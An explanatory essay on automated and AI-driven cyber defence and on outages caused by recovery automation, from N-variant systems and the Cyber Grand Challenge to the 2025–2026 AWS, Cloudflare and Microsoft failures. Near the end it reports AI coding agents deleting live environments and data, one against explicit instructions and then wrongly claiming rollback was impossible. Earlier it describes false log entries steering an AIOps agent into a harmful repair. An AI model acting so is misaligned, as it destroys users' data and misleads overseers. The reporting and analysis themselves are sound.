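In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), a University of Virginia group that included John Knight ran two variants of a program side by side on the same inputs. One variant used only the lower half of the memory addresses and the other only the upper half. An attack that depends on a particular address can work in at most one of them. The other crashes, and a monitor treats the difference as a sign of attack. Unlike random memory locations, this arrangement does not have to stay secret, because an attacker who knows exactly how the variants differ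 still needs a single input that works on both.

The guarantee covers only attacks that depend on a property that differs between the variants. If a program's login check has a mistake in its logic, every variant lets the intruder in and the monitor detects no difference. Variants can also behave differently when there is no attack, for example because they read the clock at slightly different moments, so the monitor has to give them identical times and random numbers. Running two variants takes roughly twice the computing power of running one. When the variants disagree, the monitor usually has to stop or restart the service, so an attacker who can't get in may still be able to interrupt it.

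### Moving targets

Most intrusions begin with the attacker finding out what a network contains. *Moving-target defence* makes that information outdated by changing network addresses, software versions or memory locations while the system runs.

How well regular changes protect a system depends on the attacker's preparation time *S* and the interval between changes *T*. If *S* is less than *T*, an attacker who starts at a random moment finishes before the next change with probability 1 − *S*/*T*. For an attacker who needs 15 minutes, that probability is 75 per cent with hourly changes and 25 per cent with changes every 20 minutes. But an attacker who notices a change and starts immediately succeeds every time at either interval. Stopping that attacker requires changes less than 15 minutes apart, or even closer together if software speeds up the attacker's reconnaissance.

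Changing a secret repeatedly gives surprisingly little protection against pure guessing. If a secret has *N* possible values and never changes, an attacker who rules out one value per guess needs (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the system picks a new value after every guess, the average is *N*. Constant change therefore only doubles the work, as Shacham and colleagues noted, and making the secret one bit longer has the same effect.

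Frequent changes can also break connections during normal use. Legitimate users have to find the service after it moves, and an intruder with a stolen account may learn the new address the same way they do.

### Immune systems for computers

In 1994, nine years before *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Jeffrey Kephart proposed an immune system against computer viruses. Decoy programs would attract a virus, software would extract a pattern that identifies it, and the infected machine would send that pattern to its neighbours so that protection would spread faster than the virus. IBM later developed the idea into a commercial product that sent suspicious files to a central laboratory for automatic analysis.

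The same year, Stephanie Forrest, Alan Perelson and colleagues copied the way the body trains its immune cells. Their method, *negative selection*, generates detectors at random and discards any that match the system's normal data. Anything that later matches a remaining detector is treated as foreign. If each detector matches a random pattern with probability *p*, then *N* detectors miss an intrusion with probability of about e^(−*Np*). With *p* at 1 per cent, 230 detectors miss about one intrusion in ten. Each machine can generate its own detectors, so an attack that gets past one machine may not get past another. If five machines each miss one intrusion in ten independently, one in 100,000 gets past all five.

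It is hard to produce detectors that match nothing normal. If a random candidate matches any one normal pattern with probability *p*, it matches none of *M* patterns with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. A system with 100 normal patterns needs about 630 candidates to obtain 230 detectors, but one with 1,000 needs over five million. Researchers found faster ways to generate detectors, but a real computer has many normal patterns, and they keep changing. Forrest's later profiles of system calls avoided the problem by storing normal patterns instead of detectors for abnormal ones.

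DARPA returned to the analogy in 2010 with its CRASH programme (Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts). Popular Science's *DARPA Looking to Reinvent Network Security, With Inspiration from Adaptive Biological Systems* describes a design with two layers. The innate layer would use hardware and software to rule out a fixed set of old problems, such as violations of memory integrity. The adaptive layer would recognise new attacks and repair the damage, using models of how the software was supposed to behave, much as AWDRAT did.

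The innate layer has had clearer success. CRASH funded early work on CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge and the research institute SRI. CHERI attaches limits to every memory reference, and a program cannot use the reference to reach memory outside those limits. Arm made a prototype chip, and in 2020 Microsoft researchers estimated that CHERI would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. This kind of protection involves no detection or learning, so an attacker cannot train it to accept an attack, which is a considerable advantage over the adaptive layer.

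### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge pitted automatic defences against automatic attackers. *Imagine if your computer could heal itself when attacked* (Johnson, 2016) reports that more than 100 teams entered the qualifying rounds and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Each finalist's machine ran the same specially written network services. It had to find flaws in them, patch its own copies and attack the other teams' copies, with no human help. Some of the services contained imitations of famous flaws, including those exploited by the Morris worm of 1988 and SQL Slammer, which infected 75,000 computers in ten minutes in 2003.

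Patching a service to defend it could lower a machine's score. In each of about 95 rounds, a machine's score for a service was the product of three numbers. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke a function or slowed the service down. Security was 2 if no opponent successfully attacked the service in that round, and 1 otherwise. The third number rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents the machine attacked successfully. Installing a patch also took the service offline for a round, and the service scored zero for that round.

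So a machine had to decide whether a patch was worth installing. Suppose *R* rounds remain, the patched version has availability *A*, and opponents would break the unpatched version in a fraction *q* of rounds. Leaving it alone scores 2 − *q* per round on average. A patch that stops every attack scores 2*A* per round, except in the first. Patching pays if

2*A*(*R* − 1) > (2 − *q*)*R*.

With 20 rounds left and a patch that keeps availability at 95 per cent, patching is worthwhile only if opponents would otherwise succeed in more than about 20 per cent of rounds. At 80 per cent availability, the threshold rises to 48 per cent. Below about 53 per cent, leaving the program unpatched is better even if opponents would succeed in every round. Opponents also received copies of the patched programs, so they could study each defence and look for a way around it.

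Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from Team TechX, came second, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third. Mayhem stopped working properly partway through the final but won because of its earlier lead. It then entered the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last, although it beat some of the human teams for part of the event.

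The machines showed that the whole cycle of finding, attacking and patching flaws could run unattended. But the services ran on a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls, whereas Linux has hundreds. One DARPA office director told Johnson there was "still a huge gap" between the contest and use on company networks. Real networks also lack a referee who measures how much each patch damages a service.

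### Self-healing hardware and a 16-second repair

In 2025 DARPA demonstrated the same cycle on a single device. DARPA's *Cyber First Aid* (2025) describes a system from a small company, URSA, that detected an attack, had a language model write a patch, checked the patch with formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program) and installed it in the running program's memory. This took less than 16 seconds and needed no restart. DARPA chose that timescale because a patient whose pacemaker fails may have only minutes to live, and it wants to reduce the time to milliseconds.

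The repaired device was a pacemaker simulator running on a laptop, though DARPA calls it a "compromised medical device". The agency rates the work at level 3 on its nine-point scale of technological readiness, an early proof of concept. It gives no number of trials, failure rate or false alarm rate, so the 16-second result shows that the steps can fit together quickly, but it does not show how often they produce a sound repair. The proof step is still promising because most AI-written patches that fail have already passed weaker tests. But a proof covers only the conditions someone has stated. The programme's manager, Bernard McShea, says that an attack means the original assumptions about the system were incomplete, and he wants the software to infer the missing condition from the patch.

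McShea also manages Red-C, a programme that DARPA's *Watch out for the bus!* introduced in January 2025. A computer's *bus* carries data between components such as the disk controller, graphics card and network card. These components generally trust one another, so an attacker who controls one can misuse the others, and a security program running on the main processor may not detect this. Red-C would change the firmware, the built-in software in each component, so that components record evidence, monitor their neighbours, and repair and protect one another. It focuses on PCIe and CXL, two common connection standards.

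A small preliminary project detected 99 per cent of ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment) and added 6 per cent to the components' computing load. DARPA also points to earlier research on solid-state drives that could recover files from up to three days before. The detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because almost all disk activity is harmless. Mutual monitoring also raises the Byzantine problem, in which components need a way to reach agreement even when one of them sends false reports. For example, a compromised network card could report that a healthy disk controller is infected.

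### AI agents that defend networks

Researchers have trained software agents to defend whole networks since about 2020, mostly in simulators. Defence researchers from several allied countries organise the best-known tests, the CAGE Challenges. In the fourth challenge, five agents protect different parts of a simulated military network for 500 steps. They can inspect machines, restore them, set up decoys and block traffic, and they lose points when an attacker does damage or when ordinary users can't work.

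An agent can do well by learning the simulator. The winner of the second challenge, from Cardiff University, recognised from the first few moves which of two scripted attackers it faced and switched to a strategy trained against that one. This worked under the challenge's rules, but a real attacker can change tactics. CybORG++, a 2024 rebuild of that challenge's simulator, fixed several bugs. A trained agent can come to rely on such bugs as easily as on the simulator's intended rules. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), Castro, Campbell and colleagues used language models as defenders in the fourth challenge. These models need no training on the particular network and can explain their choices, but the network was still simulated.

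In such simulators, restoring a machine normally removes the intruder in a fixed number of steps. On a real network, restoring a machine might fail, destroy unsaved work or shut down a service that nobody knew depended on it. Simulated alarms also come in a tidy format with a known error rate.

A test on working machines suggests that a system is much harder to defend when it must also maintain normal service. In *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents in 23 contests in which each side defended its own machine and attacked the other's. The agents patched a vulnerability in 54.3 per cent of cases and broke into the other machine in 28.3 per cent. The defence rate fell to 23.9 per cent when success also required keeping the service available, and to 15.2 per cent when it required preventing every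 intrusion as well. Under those conditions there was no significant difference between attack and defence. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, and the machines were contest targets without real users, so the drop in the defence rate is more informative than the exact figures.

### The race between patch and exploit

By 2026 attackers as well as defenders were automating, but a member of the Mayhem team had asked about human attackers in Johnson's report: "If you can patch faster than humans can exploit, then you've solved hacking, right?"

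A published patch shows attackers where the old version was vulnerable, so machines need to be updated before attackers develop an exploit. If half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch each week, 12.5 per cent are still vulnerable to an exploit that appears after three weeks. The share is 67 per cent if the exploit appears after four days, and 91 per cent if it appears after one day. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time from disclosure to active exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

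In some cases, the time from disclosure to exploit has since become even shorter. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software that attackers were already exploiting in late August 2026. Researchers using language models produced working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used language models hit hundreds of organisations.

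In September, Google's threat analysts said they had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November they reported finding one, an AI framework on an exposed server. It turned newly published patches for popular web applications into exploits and launched them without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites, so its operator had certainly broken into some systems, but it is unclear how many of those break-ins the framework carried out alone.

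Other findings from the same analysts favour attackers in some ways and defenders in others. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. August had 22 zero-day exploits, which attackers use before a patch exists, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. But defenders also face many AI-written exploits that don't work, and autonomous attack tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects these tools to become stealthier.

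PHP is the programming language used by some 70 per cent of websites. The emergency fixes to it in October 2026 show how the time is spent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw; work on a fix repeatedly stalls |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI independently report how serious it is |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit the flaws |
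| 20 October | The flaws' identifiers leak online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes; mass attempts begin soon afterwards |
| 26 October | Decoy servers at one laboratory have recorded over 50,000 attempts |
| 28 October | Reports appear of 24 compromised firewalls and a breached US government-linked network |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

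The longest delay came before anyone knew how serious the first flaw was. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that every fix the security team considered had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing programs, and others would have required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The team was small, worked by consensus and knew of no way for an attacker to run code through the flaw, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a "structural failure". The fix became the top priority after the reports of 11 August, but the release took another 71 days, even with people eventually working through weekends. AI tools help the team check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Faster patch writing, even by a system that takes 16 seconds, would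 not have settled which programs it was acceptable to break.

The first attempts still came four days before the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) shows related scanning about five hours before the flaws were officially published. Installing the fix then took more time. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes reports of websites going into maintenance mode as a precaution, so the defence itself reduced availability.

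SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of the feared widespread exploitation by 26 October. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys he had made easy to break into. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts on its sensors by 28 October but only two successes, both from the same address. Early reports both overstated and understated the attacks. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, then reported the firewall break-ins, which the article attributes to hackers linked to China.

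*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) says the outcome was mild because the largest hosting companies had received the fixes before the public release and the flaws were hard to exploit. The early distribution of fixes was a success for people coordinating in private, while the difficulty of exploitation was luck. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. A low number of break-ins can't settle that question, because the emergency response may have kept the number low. Many servers remained unpatched, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October fixes had been incomplete.

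Patching faster would therefore mean speeding up the whole process, including deciding what a patch may break and updating machines whose owners don't know what software they run. No patch exists for a zero-day attack, so only defences that don't depend on knowing the flaw can help, such as CHERI's limits on memory access or running different variants of a program.

### Turning a defence against its owner

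Any automatic response gives an attacker a way to make the system act. For example, locking an account after five wrong passwords stops an intruder from guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows the username lock out the owner. A firewall that blocks the apparent source of an attack may cut off a customer or supplier if the attacker has falsified the source. The attacker doesn't need access to the system in either case.

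Systems that learn have a subtler version of this weakness. In 2006 Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described an "allergy attack" on software that writes its own filters. The attacker supplies misleading examples until the software produces a filter that blocks normal traffic, much as an allergic immune system reacts to pollen. Conversely, if a detector keeps updating its baseline for normal activity, an attacker can change behaviour so gradually that the eventual attack looks ordinary.

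AI agents give attackers another route, because these agents read logs, and logs contain text that outsiders can influence, such as the name of a requested page. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that false log entries can lead an agent to make a harmful repair. The paper also proposes a filter that removes text supplied by outsiders before the agent sees it, which is possible because most log data has a fixed structure.

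An attacker who can provoke responses can change whether responding is worthwhile. Anderson and colleagues' condition for their Metacognitive Loop was *DV* > *FI*, where *F* is the number of false alarms and *I* is the loss from each unnecessary response. Engineers can measure *F* in advance when disturbances are random, but an attacker can raise it at will, so a test on ordinary traffic doesn't show that the condition will hold during an attack. The defender has more control over *I* than over *F*.

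A milder response can reduce *I*. A growing delay after each wrong password slows guessing almost as well as a lock, and the owner can still get in. The system can also make blocks expire automatically and limit how many it imposes. If it imposes at most ten an hour and each lasts 30 minutes, an attacker can keep no more than about five legitimate users cut off at a time on average, however many false alarms the attacker creates. The drawback is that a real attack from hundreds of addresses will mostly get through, so the operator needs a different response to such attacks. A list of addresses that the system may never block, such as those of the payment provider and the administrators, protects the most important connections, provided an attacker can't impersonate them.

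Defenders can also make it harder for an attacker to raise *F*. Before isolating a machine, the system can require evidence from two sources that an attacker would have to compromise separately, such as the machine's own log and a record of its traffic kept elsewhere. Digital signatures make it harder to forge messages between components. Engineers can test a learning detector against a fixed set of old attacks after each update, which would reveal any drift in what it classifies as normal. Striking back at the attacker's machines is legally restricted and especially easy to exploit, because an attacker can route the attack through a hospital's computers so that the defender damages those instead.

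## When does automatic recovery cause or worsen a failure?

An automatic response can do damage even when no attacker provokes it. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2017) suggested that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose was to make the system more reliable.

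He had noticed the pattern in Amazon's accounts of three outages at AWS, its cloud business. In 2017 an engineer was investigating a slow billing system. In 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service, following a procedure presumably designed for fault tolerance. In 2012 the program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. Because he drew the conjecture from these cases, they can't also serve as a test of it.

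The conjecture would be wrong if major outages at mature services usually began with an ordinary fault, such as a bad release or a cut cable, and the recovery systems then worked as designed. But the word "involve" makes the conjecture easy to satisfy, because large services contain so much recovery software that some of it will be active in almost any outage. A fairer test would be whether such software plays a bigger part in major incidents than in minor ones, but companies seldom publish reports on minor incidents.

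### How retries keep an overload going

Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives the example of a request that passes through three layers of software on its way to a database, with each layer trying a failed call up to four times. If the database is down, the top layer calls the middle layer four times, the middle layer calls the bottom layer four times for each of those calls, and the bottom layer does the same to the database. One request therefore causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls.

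Retries add little load when few calls fail, so a test on a healthy system would barely show the problem. If each database call fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, one request causes (1 − *p*⁶⁴)/(1 − *p*) calls on average. That is 1.1 calls if one in ten fails, 2 if half fail and 10 if nine in ten fail.

The extra load can also outlast its original cause. Suppose a service can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Its users' programs stop waiting for a reply after a few seconds and try each request up to three times in total.

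| Stage | Capacity per second | New requests per second | Load including retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Half the servers fail | 50 | 80 | Up to 240 |
| The servers return | 100 | 80 | Up to 240 |
| The operator admits only 30 new requests a second | 100 | 30 | At most 90, then 30 |

When half the servers fail, a queue builds up. Once the wait exceeds the time limit, the remaining servers spend their time on requests whose senders have already given up and tried again. They run at full capacity, but almost nobody gets an answer in time. When the other servers return, the load is still far above 100, so requests keep timing out, senders keep retrying, and the service stays down even though every server works.

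In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson, Charapko and colleagues gave the name *metastable failure* to an overload that feedback keeps going after its trigger is gone. They observed that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues worked out the normal load below which a service always recovers once the trigger is gone. This threshold is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can worsen the overload. Here it is 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. Above it, recovery depends on how large the trigger was and how long it lasted. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. One database cluster in their survey normally ran at 10 to 30 per cent of capacity and recovered from a severe overload by itself, but most operators consider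 that much idle equipment too expensive.

An overload can sustain itself even without retries. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90 per cent of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache restarts empty at that load, all 3,000 requests reach the database, ten times what it can handle. Its answers time out before they can refill the cache, so the cache stays empty.

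Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from Twitter, where some of the researchers worked, which brought the total to 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs accounted for about 45 per cent of triggers. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted over three days. In more than half the cases, engineers had to reduce the load to recover.

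Metastable failures are a small share of the incidents in those reports, but Huang and colleagues attribute at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade to them. The count is uncertain because many reports gave little detail and the researchers had to judge whether feedback was present. One of the four is Hochstein's 2015 case. In another, from December 2021, an increase in capacity overloaded Amazon's internal network. That network also carries AWS's monitoring and authorisation services, so the overload affected tools that engineers needed for the repair (AWS, 2021). The trigger for a metastable failure at Twitter was a load test meant to expose problems before they caused an outage.

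### Amazon, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a bug in recovery automation that led to feedback of this kind. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans from separate locations, so that updates continue if one location fails. On the night of 19 October two copies interfered with each other:

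1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. This left DynamoDB's main address record empty.
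5. With the active plan missing, no Enactor could apply another, so engineers had to correct the record by hand.

AWS engineers restored the DNS records after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers needs a current lease on each server before it can start new customer machines there, and many leases had expired. It tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines.

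Automatic failover then removed working capacity. New machines had entered service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks even though they were sound. The checks alternated between failing and passing, which overloaded the checking system and caused delays that triggered failover. The connection errors ended after engineers turned automatic failover off.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

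Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, traces its outage of 18 November to the component that identifies bots (automated visitors). A machine-learning model scores each request using a list of traits, which the company regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network. That morning, engineers changed a database's permissions to improve security and reliability, which inadvertently caused a query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the list from its usual 60 or so traits past the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed.

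Only part of the database had the change at first, so each new list might be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Software that adds debugging information to errors used so much processing power that it slowed the network further. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to go down too, and the team suspected an attack. It took about three hours to stop the bad lists and restore most traffic.

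Cloudflare sent the list everywhere at once because attackers change tactics quickly, but this also spread the fault quickly. *Code Orange* (2025) describes a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had been changing the traffic software to protect customers from a newly published vulnerability.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

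CrowdStrike's security software runs inside the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule defined 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed the machine.

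CrowdStrike had a validator to catch faulty rules, but it was also written for 21 inputs, so it had the same mistake as the rule it was checking. Separately written programs often share mistakes in this way. The update caused more than 8 million Windows machines to restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Restarting didn't help because the security software loads early in startup and read the same faulty rule again. On many machines, someone had to remove the faulty file by hand, and it took ten days for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to come back online.

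### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service and many related services failed for almost 24 hours. Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that the executive Charles Lamanna attributed the outage to three main factors.

The first was a defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes Microsoft's preliminary report, traces it to a July fix for an earlier problem. The defect let processes on a server block one another under heavy load until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had released the fix gradually, and it ran worldwide for three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible to it.

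The second factor was a failover about 15 hours before the outage, when the messaging service Teams had a problem and switched to the gateways that email also used. The third was that nearly 14 per cent of gateway capacity was out of service, which left each remaining server with about 16 per cent more work (1/0.86). The preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report by Microsoft (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft says the combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

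As servers stopped responding at peak time in North America, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. More than 80 per cent of the gateways were unresponsive in under two hours. Barriers that should have contained the failure within a region didn't work because of a separate fault. Engineers took about three hours to establish that the high load came from missing servers, not extra users. Servers that they returned to service failed again as soon as traffic reached them.

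CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports outside measurements of the feedback. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above the expected level, while connections carrying responses fell by about 73 per cent. CircleID calls this a metastable failure. The term fits the retries, but the defect was present throughout, so feedback alone may not explain how long the outage lasted. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the official period of impact as 16:20 on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, UTC.

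### Does the conjecture hold?

These four outages are well known partly because safeguards that backfire make good stories. Adding other prominent cases gives a more mixed picture.

| Outage | Part played by recovery, protection or repair | Fits the conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software crashed its hosts | If security counts |
| Microsoft, late July 2024 | A defence amplified a denial-of-service attack | If security counts |
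| Amazon, October 2025 | DNS automation and failover | Yes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Bot defence crashed the traffic software | If security counts |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A clean-up job withdrew addresses in use | No |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | None: drones hit the data centres | No |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | Maintenance automation removed network routes | Arguably |
| Google in London, October 2026 | Faulty power-control logic after a cable failed | Arguably |
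| Microsoft, November 2026 | A bug fix, then failover | Yes |
| Workday, November 2026 | Disaster-recovery system connected to live databases | Yes |
| US air traffic control, November 2026 | None reported: routers became overloaded | No |

Details of the additional cases come from IT Pro's *Microsoft says latest outage was caused by cyber attack*, w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026), Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026), and Kerravala's *Six days, six outages* (2026). Three of the eleven outages clearly fit. The number rises to six if security software counts as reliability software, and to eight if the two arguable cases are also included. Whether "most" of them fit therefore depends on the definition of reliability software, and eleven famous outages aren't a random sample.

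A larger study gives the idea some support. Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues examined 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015 to learn why services failed despite their redundancy. They concluded that spare components are not enough, because failure detection, failover and the backups all have to work.

Deliberate changes of any kind may be the more general danger, since programs not meant to improve reliability have also caused failures. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses. Google's handbook describes nearly the same mistake from years earlier, when a program for wiping retired machines treated an empty list as all machines and erased the disks of almost an entire content-delivery network.

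In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (2026), Hochstein treats manual repairs as one example of changes that an organisation rarely makes. People have less experience with such changes, and the tools for them are less developed. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026), Deutscher reports a related explanation from Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, who linked the November outages to companies patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. The causes published so far offer little support for this explanation. Microsoft described its July update as a fix for a previous issue, not as a security patch.

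### AI agents on live systems

An AI agent that can choose its own remedy can choose a harmful one. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete the environment and recreate it, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only a tool for examining cloud costs, in one region of China. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

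Both explanations can be true. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage whether a person or a program was acting. But an ordinary script with the same permissions would have done only what its author wrote, whereas Kiro itself selected the deletion. Deleting and recreating an environment is a sensible remedy in a test system, where nobody depends on it.

Agents also deleted live data in two cases involving smaller companies. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which makes programming tools, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him a rollback was impossible. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a software company, reported that a coding agent had run into a credentials problem during a routine task and tried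 to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The PocketOS case closely fits the first half of Hochstein's conjecture, except that the intervention wasn't manual. None of these reports shows how often agents cause damage, because nobody has published how many changes agents make safely.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affects the operators who remain. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and must also take over when the automation fails.

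Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has mostly watched a machine for years may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even motivated people can't keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a program restarts automatically whenever a memory leak fills its memory, operators may learn of the leak only when restarts stop helping. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs human intervention least often, may require the most investment in training operators.

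Google's handbook reports the same problem in computing. As automation takes over, engineers lose direct contact with the system, react more slowly and no longer have an up-to-date understanding of how it works. This claim rests on the experience of engineers rather than on measurement. The recent outages are consistent with it, since AWS had no procedure for its lease problem and Cloudflare's team suspected an attack. But those problems were new and confusing, and teams with more practice might have done no better.

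A randomised trial provides firmer evidence on a related question, how AI help affects people learning a new skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. The group with AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI help wasn't significantly faster on average. The trial didn't measure whether experts lose skills, but it is relevant because future operators will have to acquire theirs.

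Many companies run drills in which they break something on purpose. Interviewed by Stiefel in *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, Hochstein argues that automated fault injection can make a system more robust in basic ways but can't replace the understanding people gain from complicated real failures.

### The failures that never happened

Incident reports omit automation's successes, as they do people's, because users notice nothing when failover works. A list of incidents therefore includes the harm automation does but omits most of its benefits.

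This selection could also produce Hochstein's pattern on its own. Metadata's *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* notes that operators have already protected mature systems against the obvious failures, so the ones that remain are hard to detect. If backup servers handle every ordinary breakdown, users will see only the breakdowns in which the backup failed too. The conjecture could then be true even of a system whose recovery software was extremely beneficial.

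Even so, preventing many failures doesn't guarantee a net benefit, because failures differ in size. Suppose 10,000 servers break each year, and without failover each breakdown would cut off one user in 10,000 for an hour. Together, these small outages would do as much harm each year as a one-hour outage for everyone. If failover prevents them all but causes a 24-hour outage for everyone once in 24 years, the two effects cancel out. The public record would contain the one disaster and none of the 240,000 small outages that failover had prevented. The essay *Failure Theory* makes a similar point about climbers who rope themselves together, which makes each a little less likely to fall but lets one fall pull down the whole group.

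Automation helps with routine faults because it can make more repairs than people could at the same speed. Justin Meza and colleagues reported in 2018 that software had repaired 99.7 per cent of the problems with Facebook's rack switches over a month, and 75 per cent of those with its core network devices. Meta's Llama 3 training run also recovered from nearly all its failures with little manual work.

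Evidence on large outages is weaker. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, the share of operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. Better power equipment could explain much of the fall. Haranas cites the institute's 2026 survey, in which 57 per cent of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. A company could measure how recovery software affects routine faults by switching it off on randomly chosen servers. But this trial would miss a worldwide cascade, which may happen once in many years and affects every server at once.

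### Stopping the feedback

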